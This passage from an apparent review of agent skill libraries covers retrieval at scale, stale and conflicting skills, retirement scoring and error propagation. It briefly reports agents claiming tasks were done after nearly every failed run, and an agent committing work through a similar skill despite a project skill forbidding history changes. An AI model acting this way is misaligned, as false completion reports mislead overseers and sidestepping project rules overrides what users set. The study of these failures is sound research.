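| Hybrid | 67.1% | 52.8% | 55.2% | 50.4% |

The hybrid method restored almost all of the lost success. With 10,000 distractors, it scored about the same as agents with neither distractors nor preselection, who reached 51.6%. There were only 82 tasks, so the small differences between the best scores are within the noise, but the gap between 38.6% and 52.8% is harder to explain by chance.

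The hybrid method did better than a plain search partly because a single query built from a long task tends to match one part of it. With 10,000 distractors, the hybrid's candidate list included every needed skill for 86.2% of tasks, compared with 78.0% for a single query. Recall still fell at the later steps. On average, the hybrid method left out 28% of the needed skills, and the agent saw but ignored another 17% and opened the remaining 55%.

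With 1,000 distractors and no preselection, an agent processed about 1.95 million input tokens per run, because the long list stayed in its input. Preselection by a language model also reduced this to about 530,000, including the selection step. However, preselection delayed the agent's start by a median of 19 seconds with the language model and 41 seconds with the hybrid method. A more serious drawback is that the agent can't recover a skill that preselection left out, even if it finds halfway through a task that it needs it. Liu and colleagues propose letting agents revise the selection as they work, but they didn't test this.

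### Skills that agents open and misuse

An agent may open the right skill file and still not follow it. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured opening and following separately in *SKILL-USE*, using 79 real skills and 177 tasks. They kept only requirements that a strong model would not meet without reading the skill, such as using a particular tool or order of steps, so an agent could not score well through general competence. They tested eight models in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex.

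Among runs that opened the right skill, the best combination of model and harness followed 63.8% of the prescribed steps, weighted by importance. Agents were usually better at avoiding forbidden actions than at completing every required one. They also followed concrete procedures, such as converting a file with a named tool, more faithfully than open-ended ones, such as planning a software architecture.

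Putting the whole skill into the prompt from the start made agents more likely to use it but hardly improved how well they followed it. Better search would therefore leave much of this failure unfixed. *SkillCoach* (2026) also found that adding distractors to the library lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for selecting skills from 98 to 78, while its score for following them remained strong.

Following a skill poorly may be worse than not using it. Han and colleagues compared each of 779 runs that opened the right skill with a run of the same model on the same task without a library. Agents that followed the skill poorly completed less of the task than without it, and those that followed it closely completed more. The researchers suggest that an agent can commit to a prescribed tool or format and then fail to carry it through. That is plausible, but a run that goes wrong for some other reason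 will also tend to miss steps and leave the task unfinished, so the poor compliance may partly be a result of the run going wrong.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that skills also fail when agents apply them in the wrong context, follow them too rigidly, or use them on tasks that need a different approach. Han and colleagues tested whether agents would avoid using a skill on 53 tasks that were similar to its subject but didn't need its procedure. The models that used skills best on suitable tasks tended to be worse at avoiding them on these. A harness that pushes agents to open more skills would probably raise recall but also increase unnecessary use.

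### Why the curves have different shapes

Han and colleagues also varied the size of the library, testing 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills in Claude Code. Agents, especially those using weaker models, opened the right skill less often with 10 skills than with one, but going from 10 to 30 changed little. As in Liu and colleagues' study, in most failures the agent opened no skill.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems*, report the largest set of measurements, with 15 models, 1,141 real skills and over three million decisions. They found that accuracy in choosing a single skill falls with the logarithm of library size:

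accuracy ≈ a − b ln N

Selection accuracy falls by the same number of percentage points each time the library doubles. This logarithmic formula explained more than 97% of the variation for every model. As libraries grew, the models' errors shifted from confusing closely related skills to choosing skills from unrelated families. The models also chose some very general "black-hole skills" for tasks that called for other skills.

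Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from the range of library sizes they tested. Going from 1 to 10 skills is a tenfold increase, but going from 10 to 30 is only threefold. On a logarithmic curve, the second step would cause about half as large a drop as the first, which could easily look flat in a small experiment. Liu and colleagues' results fit a logarithmic curve less well. Loaded recall fell by 15 points between 10 and 100 distractors and by 26 between 100 and 1,000, whereas a logarithmic curve would fall by the same amount each time.

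The experiments also measured different abilities. Li counted a choice as wrong if the model picked another version of the same skill, which becomes more likely as the list fills with near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues removed exact duplicates and measured whether agents opened the needed files while working on a task. In their comparison using the same models and skills, 1,000 distractors lowered recall by about 25 points when the models only had to select skills, and by 46 when they also had to do the task.

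How well an agent finds the right skill also depends on its harness and model. In Han and colleagues' main experiments, Kimi-K2.6 opened the right skill in 34% of runs in Claude Code and 71% in Codex. *SkillsVote* (2026) tested routing in pools of up to 79,141 skills. GPT-5.5 was the best method at every size, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did well in small and medium pools, but its performance dropped sharply at 50,000 skills. There is no reason to expect the same critical library size for every agent.

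### When a larger library is still worth having

All of these experiments measure how well an agent finds a skill as the library grows. For an agent that keeps learning, the number of tasks the whole library helps it solve matters more, and that number can rise even as the agent becomes less accurate at finding skills.

Suppose each new skill serves a new kind of task, and all kinds are equally common and equally valuable. The total benefit is then proportional to the number of skills times the chance of selecting the right one:

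benefit = N × accuracy(N)

The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* by Li gives selection accuracies of 92%, 78% and 64% for libraries of 64, 128 and 256 skills. It credits these figures to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, but they don't match that paper, whose libraries stopped at 200 skills and whose accuracies were much lower. The figures still work as an illustration. Multiplying accuracy by library size gives benefits of 59, 100 and 164, so the agent with 256 skills is much more useful overall even though it makes far more mistakes.

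In general, the benefit keeps rising as long as each doubling of the library cuts accuracy by less than half, so falling accuracy alone is not evidence of a ceiling.

The result depends heavily on what the new skills are for. An agent usually learns common tasks first, so later skills may serve rarer ones. The table adds two cases. In one, the kth skill serves tasks that come up 1/k as often as the first skill's tasks. In the other, every skill after the 64th is irrelevant or duplicates an older one. All three cases start from the same benefit.

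| Skills | Accuracy | New tasks equally common | New tasks increasingly rare | No new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 92% | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 128 | 78% | 100 | 57 | 50 |
| 256 | 64% | 164 | 53 | 41 |

When the added skills serve increasingly rare tasks, the library is already past its best size at 64 skills, even though every new skill is useful. When the added skills serve no new tasks, they only make the old skills harder to find. If the additions are a mixture, the library of 256 skills beats the library of 64 once more than about 15% of the additions serve new and equally common tasks. Duplicates do less harm than in the last column if the agent can use either copy.

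Liu and colleagues' experiment corresponds to the last column, because none of their distractors could help with the test tasks. It therefore measures the harm of a larger library but not the benefit. If each of the 1,000 distractors had been useful for its own share of tasks, and agents had opened 27% of the skills they needed, the library would have been far more valuable than a library of 100 skills where agents opened 53% of those they needed.

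The library's total benefit can peak even if every new skill serves equally common tasks. If accuracy with N skills follows the logarithmic curve a − b ln N, the benefit, N(a − b ln N), is highest when accuracy has fallen to b. In the illustrative figures, accuracy falls 14 points per doubling of the library, so b is about 0.20. If that trend continued, the benefit would peak at about 2,200 skills. Xiaoxiao Li's fitted curves fall faster, which puts the peak at about 111 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 121 for GPT-4o.

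Those early peaks probably reflect redundancy. At 200 skills and 20% accuracy, the product is 40, exactly the number of categories in the synthetic library. Most skills added near the end did jobs that the library already covered, so the assumption that each added skill serves new tasks doesn't hold there.

The calculation also leaves out the harm from a wrong choice, which can waste time or mislead the agent. The Decoder reported results from *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* in which two models did slightly worse with skills than without them under the most realistic conditions. Kimi K2.5 solved 19.8% of tasks with skills and 21.8% without, and Qwen3.5-397B solved 19.7% and 20.5%. These differences are small, but they suggest that a library can lose all its value when the right skills are hard enough to find.

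Even where the total benefit peaks, the peak limits only how many skills the agent should see at once. An agent that works best with 100 skills in view could store 10,000 and see a different 100 for each task, provided a separate mechanism can choose the right ones.

### Hierarchies and graphs

A hierarchy replaces one long list with a series of short ones. The model first chooses a category, such as document processing, and then a skill within it. If every list has ten entries and the model chooses correctly 95% of the time, a library of 1,000 skills takes three choices, and the agent finds the right skill 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. A million skills take six choices, and the agent finds the right one 74% of the time. Each tenfold increase in size reduces accuracy by only about 5% of its previous value, so the benefit of the library would keep growing with its size.

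Searching a skill library through a hierarchy of categories depends on the categories staying clear. Broad categories near the top are often vague, and a skill may belong in several of them. If the model chooses the wrong category first, it can't reach the right skill unless it can go back.

In Xiaoxiao Li's test of this idea, the model first chose a group of three similar skills, then chose a skill from that group. For libraries of 60 to 120 skills, accuracy rose from about 45% to about 84% for GPT-4o-mini and from about 63% to 72% for GPT-4o. But the skills in each group were near-synonyms, so choosing the right group would usually have been enough to do the task. The correct skill also comes first in the paper's example prompt for the final step, so a model that tends to pick the first option would score well on such a list. The experiment shows that short lists help, but the improvement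 in real work would probably be smaller.

Reorganising real libraries has also improved performance. Chen and colleagues used their fitted laws to optimise a library, which raised routing accuracy on held-out tasks from 71.3% to 91.7% and cut the share of choices captured by the wrong skill from 22.4% to 4.1%. Average success rose from 49.3% to 61.6% on one agent benchmark and from 28.4% to 34.5% on another. These benchmark results are better evidence than selection accuracy alone, because the agents had to complete tasks with the skills they chose.

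Neither a hierarchy nor an embedding search handles skills that depend on each other. In a household simulation, an agent that has to cool an apple needs skills for both picking up and cooling objects. The description of the pickup skill doesn't mention cooling, so a similarity search may miss it. A graph can directly store the dependency between the two skills.

*SkillDAG* (Bai, Wan and colleagues, 2026) organizes skills in a graph with five kinds of link. A link can record that one skill requires another, is a narrower version of it, works well with it, does the same job or conflicts with it. When the agent searches, it receives the closest matches, the skills linked to them and a list of conflicts, and then decides what to load. It can search again during the task and add or correct links based on what happened.

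The table shows average scores on SkillsBench with a library of 1,000 skills. Graph of Skills is an earlier system that also uses a graph, but it selects a fixed bundle of skills and adds it to the prompt.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Whole library in the prompt | 17.2% | 27.4% |
| Embedding search | 10.4% | 21.5% |
| Graph of Skills | 18.7% | 34.4% |
| SkillDAG | 27.3% | 36.8% |

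SkillDAG's advantage over embedding search is large but hard to interpret. In Bai and colleagues' retrieval test, embedding search scored 10.8% for placing the needed skills among its top five results. Liu and colleagues' version of embedding search found 74.1% of the needed skills on much the same benchmark with 1,000 distractors. The measures may differ in detail, but a gap that wide suggests that Bai and colleagues compared SkillDAG with a weak version of embedding search. They also tested retrieval with queries written by the SkillDAG agent, and took the other methods' task scores from an earlier paper instead of running them again.

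The comparison with Graph of Skills is more informative. SkillDAG led it by 8.6 points with MiniMax-M2.7 and by 2.4 with GPT-5.2-Codex. In ALFWorld, a household simulation, SkillDAG led by about 14 points with MiniMax-M2.7. With GPT-5.2-Codex, both methods scored 93.6%, which left little room for improvement. As the pool grew from 200 to 2,000 skills, SkillDAG's retrieval score stayed level while Graph of Skills' score fell. Liu and colleagues' hybrid method scaled to 10,000 distractors without storing any links between skills, so it is unclear how much a graph would add to a good search at that size.

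## Stale, redundant and conflicting skills

An agent can find exactly the skill it was looking for and still fail, because the skill no longer works or because another one contradicts it. Three faults build up in skill libraries over time:

- **Stale skills** were correct when the agent wrote them but no longer fit their surroundings. Suppose a calendar skill puts the participants of a meeting in a field named "attendees". If the service renames the field "guests" and ignores fields it doesn't recognise, the skill creates meetings without participants.
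- **Redundant skills** do the same job. In a collection of about 217,000 skills, *SkillCenter* (2026) found two named "fast-io" that differ only in version number and date.
- **Conflicting skills** contain rules that no output can satisfy together. One skill may start every commit message (the note that describes a change to a program) with a label such as "feat:", while another starts it with a ticket number. The agent has to break one of the rules.

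### Why a growing library collects faults

*When the World Is the Test Suite* points out that neither Voyager nor the robot-programming system ASPIRE has a step that removes old skills. Suppose such an agent adds 10 working skills a month, and 5% of its working skills break each month because their environment changes. The number of working skills can never pass 200, because at 200 as many skills break each month as the agent adds. After four years the library holds 480 skills, of which about 183 work.

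Learning can therefore level off in a changing environment even if the agent writes perfect skills and always finds them. Repairing broken skills raises the limit but doesn't remove it. If the agent immediately fixed 70% of the skills that broke, the limit would be about 667.

Some duplicates arise when an agent fails to find an existing skill, solves the task again and saves a second version. In public collections, people also copy and modify each other's skills. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) found that 66.8% of 137,470 public skills had at least one clone, usually a modified one. *SkillCenter* put only 11.5% of its collection in groups of near-duplicates, but it required a closer match, and part of its collection came from a process that produced almost no duplicates. Neither figure measures how many duplicates a single agent would write.

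Any two skills can conflict, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the library. Ten skills form 45 pairs, and 1,000 form 499,500. Most pairs are unrelated, but overlaps are already common. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed which skills the coding agent Claude Code would load in 20,947 public software projects. They found that nearly one in four installed skills did the same job as another in the same project.

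### Skills that no longer match their tools

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a tool changes without warning. The study used a small calendar, task list and mail service, each with two versions that differed in one detail. An agent completed a task on one version, then a similar task on either the same version or the other. After a change, the service accepted outdated requests without reporting an error.

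In one experiment, the later task referred to something from the earlier one, such as "my review panel", so the agent needed its memory. The table shows average success rates for six models.

| Where the agent kept its experience | Tool unchanged | Tool changed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% |
| Notes retrieved from memory | 96% | 76% |
| Skill (a script and a note) | 91% | 61% |

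An outdated skill was still far better than no memory here, because it also held facts that the task required. Outdated experience did more harm when the agent could have managed without it. In another experiment, the documentation gave the range of a value, such as priorities from 1 to 4, but not which end was highest. Agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, those with valid experience in all of them, and those with outdated experience in 23%.

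The experienced agents had largely stopped checking the documentation, searching it before making a change in at most 6% of their runs. Even when the tool's definition listed the new field or value, they succeeded only 49% of the time. More practice lowered their success rate after a change, from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten.

With complete documentation, the agent reported that the task was done at the end of 347 of the 348 failed runs. A learning loop that relied on such reports would count these failures as successes and keep the stale skill.

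Announcing that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. When the request told the agent to read the documentation, success was 99% if the documentation was complete but only 25% if it wasn't. Telling the agent to inspect the stored result and correct any mistakes worked better overall, with success rates of 91% and 69% in those two cases, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. One model, Qwen3.8-Flash, made this check without being told to and nearly always recovered.

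The services were small, and Xu and colleagues deliberately chose silent changes, without the error messages that would give the agent a reason to look again. But silent failures also occur outside software services. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a robot program that succeeded in 94.4% of new starting positions but only 9% after the camera moved, because it never checked where the camera was.

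Another approach is to check a skill's assumptions before using it. SkillGuard, the system in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), identifies the packages, services and settings a skill depends on and checks whether they still exist in the expected form. In a study of 49 real skills, by a conservative count, about 86% of the problems it reported were genuine. That figure does not account for problems SkillGuard missed.

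Once an agent finds a stale skill, it has to repair it without damaging the parts that are still correct. *Repo2Skill-Evo* gave agents a set of skills for a software project and the complete code changes in its next release. Across 105 releases, the typical skill set contained 92 outdated lines. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 score, at 69.7%. This score combines the share of outdated lines that an agent changed with the share of its edits that were to outdated lines. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the outdated lines, but nearly half of its edits were to other lines.

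These models are from early 2026, so current ones may do better. Any change to an outdated line earns credit, even if the replacement is wrong. The researchers picked releases that broke at least some skills, so the results don't show how often releases do so.

### Two skills for the same job

Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, gave models two skill files, each with six rules, for the same writing or coding job. In each file, one rule contradicted a rule in the other file, one was the same in both, and one was compatible with the other file only if the model arranged its output carefully. The other three conflicted with nothing. The best possible answer could therefore satisfy 11 of the 12 rules, or 92%.

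Seven models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when they had only that skill, but 61% to 62% of the rules when they had two conflicting skills. Following one skill completely and ignoring the other would give 58%, because the two share a rule. So the models mostly followed one skill and dropped the other, including its rules that didn't conflict. Adding a skill for an unrelated job had no effect, which rules out prompt length as the cause.

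One skill completely displaced the other's unique rules in 45% to 78% of outputs. Much of this was caused by the worked example at the end of each skill file, which showed an output that followed only that file's rules. When both files ended with an example that followed both sets of rules, the rate fell to between 1% and 15% on the six models tested. Stating which skill had priority did not bring the lost rules back.

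Merging the files worked best, but the result depended on which model merged them. With files merged by Claude Opus 5.5, all seven models followed 96% to 99% of the rules that could all be followed at once. When each model merged the files itself, they followed 71% to 95%. A weak frozen model may therefore be unable to clean up its own library well. The models tested were small or fairly old, with GPT-4.1 among the strongest, so newer models may handle two skills better.

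In ordinary use, an agent with two similar skills often opens only one of them. Yan and colleagues ran 312 pairs of similar skills in Claude Code. Installing a similar skill reduced use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for an unrelated skill. Task completion did not fall. In one case, a project's skill for saving progress forbade any change to the version history. The agent used a similar skill instead and committed the work, but still completed the task. A learning curve based only on completed tasks would not show this kind of damage.

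Exact copies of a skill don't contradict each other, but they make the library harder to maintain. If the agent repairs one copy, the other stays stale. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that copies also divide the evidence about whether a skill works. If the harness waits for 100 uses before it judges a skill, two copies used equally often need 200 uses in total.

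### Library size and the share of bad skills

A large library can do worse because of its size or because more of its skills are faulty. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) tried to separate these two causes. It tested several planning methods on 185 household tasks from ALFWorld, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills. The researchers made faulty skills by altering real ones, for example by adding outdated references, removing files or declaring the wrong output type.

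In one series, the faulty share rose with library size from 15% to 90%. In the other, they describe it as fixed at half. These are the success rates:

| Method | Rising share: 200 skills | Rising share: 2,000 skills | Half faulty: 200 skills | Half faulty: 2,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ranks the skills | 51.0% | 49.4% | 51.0% | 52.4% |
| Keyword and similarity search | 43.4% | 35.9% | 42.7% | 35.9% |
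| Graph of dependencies | 44.1% | 42.0% | 42.7% | 49.0% |
| Agent that repairs skills during a task | 41.6% | 40.9% | 39.6% | 43.2% |
| SkillOps | 79.5% | 80.5% | 79.5% | 83.8% |

When the share was held at half, every method except search did better with the larger library, but when the share rose, every method except SkillOps did worse. This suggests that quality matters more than size for most methods, while a larger library hurts search in both cases.

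The comparison has serious problems, though. The paper's list of library contents shows no faulty skills in the library of 200 and half faulty in those of 500 or more, which matches neither description. A table that should show the results for the rising series repeats those of the constant one. No library had more than 229 distinct real skills, so the larger ones added copies and altered versions but no new abilities. Those skills came from SkillsBench, whose tasks in areas such as finance and manufacturing have little to do with housework.

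SkillOps records what each skill needs and produces, and uses these records both to clean the library and to plan tasks. Removing the upkeep lowered its success rate from 79.5% to 71.9%, whereas removing the planner lowered it to 15.7%. When Song and colleagues gave cleaned libraries to seven other methods, success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 points. That test used 200 skills, where there was the least to clean up, so it may understate the benefit for a neglected library.

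### Ratchet

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ratchet*, followed a library with regular upkeep over a longer run. Their agent used Claude Opus 4.7 to solve short Python programming problems without running the code. They discarded the problems that the model had solved in all five preliminary runs and sampled 100 of the rest, using 60 for practice and 40 for testing. Each round has five steps:

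1. The model attempts the test problems. For each one, it can load one skill or none.
2. It attempts the practice problems in the same way.
3. A separate call to the same model labels the practice failures by type of mistake.
4. The harness groups failures from the last six rounds by label. If a group has at least three failures and no existing skill covers it, the model can write a skill about avoiding that mistake. It follows a fixed writing guide and adds at most two skills per round.
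5. The harness scores each skill as successes minus failures, divided by trials. It retires a skill that has had at least 100 trials and scores −0.10 or less. At most 50 skills can be active, so a new one may push out the skill with the lowest score.

In three runs of 100 rounds, the average success rate on the test problems rose from 0.258 before the agent had any skills to 0.584 over the last ten rounds. Without skills, it stayed flat. The test scores had some influence on learning, because the harness restored an earlier skill library if the score stayed well below its best for five rounds. This may have raised the late scores slightly.

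Zhang and colleagues report that the score converges above 0.58 but don't say in which round it flattens. The cap on the number of skills is probably not the cause of the plateau, since doubling it to 100 left the average gain about the same. They expect the skills to make the model more reliable on problems it can already solve sometimes, without changing its pass@k. If they are right, the range of problems the frozen model can solve would set the ceiling, but they did not test this.

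The method also seemed to help Claude Code fix real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The success rate rose from 0.65 without skills to an average peak of 0.87 within 20 rounds. But peaks exaggerate progress, because with 60 test tasks, luck alone could put the best of 20 rounds as much as 0.11 above the average.

The table shows the results on the Python problems when the researchers changed parts of the system. The gain is the average success rate over the last ten rounds minus the average over the first ten.

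| Version | Gain | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | +0.328 | 50 |
| Never load a skill | +0.002 | 42 |
| Always load the top search result | +0.077 | 42 |
| No writing guide | +0.187 | 50 |
| Hasty retirement | −0.019 | 2 |
| No merging of similar failure labels | +0.374 | 50 |
| No check for existing coverage | +0.363 | 50 |
| Cap of 100 | +0.317 | 100 |
| Rewrite the guide every ten rounds | +0.372 | 50 |

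Removing either check for duplicates did no harm, perhaps because the writing guide already kept the skills distinct or because 100 problems are too few to produce many duplicates. Doubling the cap made results less predictable, with gains ranging from 0.172 to 0.440 across the three runs.

The workshop version of *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that upkeep, not writing, is the bottleneck for self-taught agents, and that an unmanaged library would fill with poor skills until it did worse than no library. But none of its experiments let a library grow without a cap or retirement. The tested version with no gain never loaded a skill, so it can't show what an unmanaged library does. Two of the largest losses came from removing the writing guide and the model's choice of skill, which are about writing and routing. Upkeep may well matter, but these experiments don't show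 that it matters most.

### What the retirement score measures

*Ratchet* includes a proof that the agent's expected success rate cannot fall far below its rate without skills, p₀:

expected success ≥ p₀ − (τ + ε) − Cδ

τ = 0.10 is the retirement threshold with its sign reversed, and ε ≈ 0.20 is the allowed error in a skill's estimated benefit after 100 trials. C = 50 is the cap, and δ = 0.001 is the chance that one skill's estimate is off by more than ε. The allowed loss is therefore τ + ε + Cδ ≈ 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.35. On the Python problems, p₀ was 0.258, so the guaranteed minimum success rate is about −0.09. Since a success rate can't be negative anyway, the guarantee adds no information for these problems.

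It also rests on a false assumption. The proof treats a skill's score as an unbiased estimate of its gain over having no skill. If a skill succeeds with probability q, its true gain is q − p₀, but its score averages

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

The two are equal only when q + p₀ = 1. Otherwise the harness can retire helpful skills and keep harmful ones:

| Success without the skill | Success with the skill | True gain | Average score | Likely result |
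|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 44% | +0.18 | −0.12 | Retired |
| 90% | 50% | −0.40 | 0 | Kept |

The skill in the last row causes a loss of 0.40, which is more than the guarantee allows. The error term ε is also too small, because its calculation assumes outcomes of 0 and 1, but the score uses −1 and 1. Correcting this doubles ε to about 0.39 and raises the total allowed loss to 0.54. The proof also leaves out the first 100 trials of each skill, when the retirement rule can't remove it.

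To estimate the real gain, the harness would have to attempt the same tasks with and without the skill, which requires extra runs. *Beyond Gain* (2026) notes that some retirement rules make this comparison, while the one in *Library Drift* uses only the runs that included the skill. A lenient judge can keep that kind of rule from working by passing failed attempts, so that bad skills never score low enough to be retired. Ratchet avoided this problem on the Python tasks because a program checked the answers.

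### The cost of forgetting useful skills

The flawed score also helps explain why retiring skills too early eliminated the gain. In that version, the harness retired a skill after as few as 20 trials if its score was zero or less. A skill had to succeed more than half the time to be kept, even though the model solved these problems only about a quarter of the time without help.

Small samples made the problem worse. A skill with a true success rate of 55% would more than double the average, yet it has a 41% chance of failing the check at its 20th trial. Under the normal settings, its chance of failing at the 100th trial is about 3%. The hasty version changed both the number of trials and the threshold, so the experiment doesn't show which change did more damage. The final gain of −0.019 is too close to zero to establish active harm, but the library had clearly lost its value.

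A cap can also remove skills before there is enough evidence to judge them. In the full system, the model used skills in about 7,200 attempts, so at most 72 skills can have reached 100 trials. The harness retired 89, so at least 17 were removed before reaching 100 trials, probably because of the cap. The agent still improved on this set of problems despite these losses.

Other systems try to protect skills that have had little use. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* shields new skills from its cap and lets the agent recreate a retired skill if the old failures return, unless the skill was harmful. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) removes a skill for its errors only after a minimum number of uses, and tolerates a somewhat higher error rate in older skills. *Selm* is stricter and blocks retired skills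 from returning under the same name. This stops a bad skill from coming back repeatedly but makes a mistaken retirement harder to undo.

Deleting skills because an agent rarely uses them risks losing valuable ones. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a system that deletes skills after a long period of little use, merges similar ones and turns some of the rest into standing rules that appear in every prompt. Deleting unused skills keeps the list short, but a skill for closing the yearly accounts might go unused for eleven months and still be valuable. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* also notes that focused libraries become stale when the mix of tasks changes.

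Ratchet reduces this risk by hiding retired skills from the search while keeping them and their records on disk. Evidence from a different kind of memory suggests that how a harness removes information also matters. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) deleted parts of coding agents' records while the agents were working. One agent got stuck in loops in 67 runs when scattered fragments amounting to half of the tool output were removed, but in only eight when whole turns were removed and a notice was left in their place. The agents sometimes mistook the fragmented output for damaged files and tried to repair them.

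## Errors that spread into later skills and actions

A mistake in a stored skill can affect every later task that uses the skill and every new skill that the agent bases on it. Deleting the skill stops the agent from loading it again, but other skills already based on it may contain the same mistake. A wrong action can also ruin the rest of a task, but its effects usually end when the next task starts from a clean state.

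### Long chains of actions

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. In general, an agent with a success rate of p per step has a p^t chance of completing t steps without a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that small gains in p therefore allow much longer tasks. The chance of a flawless run falls to one half after about 34 steps at 98%, but only after about 690 steps at 99.9%.

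Checks and retries greatly change these numbers. The table shows results for the same 20-step task when the agent can retry once after detecting an error, or can vote on each step.

| Method | Success | Average number of steps attempted |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 67% | 20 |
| Check the finished task, then redo all of it | 89% | 27 |
| Check each step, catching half of the errors | 81% | 20.2 |
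| Check each step, catching every error | 99.2% | 20.4 |
| Vote on each step until one answer leads by two | 99.2% | 42 |

A perfect check after every step takes less work and is more effective than one at the end. These figures assume that the agent can undo a wrong step, which it can't do with a sent email, and that the check never rejects a correct step. They also assume that mistakes are random. If the model instead always gets a particular 2% of steps wrong, retries and votes don't help, and every row falls back to 67%.

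The voting method comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The harness samples answers to a step until one has k more votes than any other. If the correct answer has only one competitor, it wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At 98% reliability, a lead of five votes would be enough to complete a million steps without a mistake 99.6% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues tried the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, made each move in a separate call that contained only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. With a required lead of three votes, it solved the puzzle without an error.

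The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so the experiment shows that a model can carry out a known procedure reliably, not that it can find one. Voting also works only if the correct answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model usually makes the same mistake, adding votes makes that mistake more likely to win.

In practice, steps are not independent. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers, then edited the record to make a chosen share of the earlier totals wrong. Models that answered directly, even very large ones, made more mistakes when the record contained more errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The best reasoning model in the study, GPT-5, could add up 2,176 numbers in one response with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent,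 that would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

There is also evidence that agents do better on long tasks than the simple formula predicts. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls during a task. One possible reason is that some tasks are easier for the agent than others. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets each step right 96% of the time on the rest. It averages 98% per step, so the simple formula predicts that it will complete 13% of 100-step tasks, but it completes 51%.

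### Agents that repeat remembered mistakes

An agent that stores its past attempts can carry a mistake from one task to the next. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that look up similar past tasks and use the stored answers as examples. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies network attacks. Most of the experiments used the small model GPT-4o-mini.

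The more a new task resembled a remembered one, the more the agent's answer resembled the remembered answer, even when the remembered answer was wrong. The table shows success rates under four rules for adding to memory.

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
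| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything led to worse results than not learning at all. The last row is an idealised case, because an agent in real use rarely has the correct answer to compare with.

Xiong and colleagues also isolated the effect of errors in memory by replacing the driving agent's stored answers with correct ones while keeping the retrieved examples the same. Success improved immediately. When the agent stored every attempt, or every attempt that a language model approved, the gap between using correct answers and using its own widened as the run went on. This would be expected if agents copy mistakes, store the results and copy those too. With the strictest storage rule, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own answers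 than with the correct ones.

Bad advice does not always do this much damage. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) gave Qwen3-Coder-Next skills with deliberately incorrect rules on 30 tasks involving everyday apps. The model succeeded on 20% of the tasks, compared with 23% without skills and 40% with correct versions of the same skills. It completed about one fewer task with the incorrect rules than with no skills, so in this small test it seems to have ignored or worked around most of those rules.

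### Faults copied into new skills

A fault can pass from an old skill to a new one if the model sees the old skill while writing the new one. It can also pass indirectly, when the old skill leads the agent to make a mistake during a task and the model then turns the record of that task into a new skill. In the second case, the fault can return even after the agent has deleted the old skill.

A small calculation shows how much copying could matter. Suppose the model introduces a fresh mistake into 5% of new skills, and it writes each one with a randomly chosen older skill as an example. If the example is faulty, the new skill copies the fault with probability c. In the long run, the faulty share f of the library satisfies

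f = 0.05 + 0.95 × c × f

The share of faulty skills is 5% without copying, about 10% for c = 0.5 and 34% for c = 0.9. Copying can multiply the number of faulty skills, but they make up most of the library only if copying is almost perfect. Copying also makes checks more valuable. A check that stops 80% of faulty skills and no good ones would reduce the share from 5% to 1% without copying, and from 34% to 1.3% for c = 0.9, because the model can't copy a fault that never enters the library.

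Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, describe the process with an update rule:

M_r = M_{r−1} ∪ G(S_r), where S_r ∼ π(· | M_{r−1})

M_{r−1} is the library after the previous round. π is the process by which the model writes the new skills S_r from its latest attempts, with the old library in its input. G is the check that determines which new skills enter the library. If there is no check, G admits every new skill.

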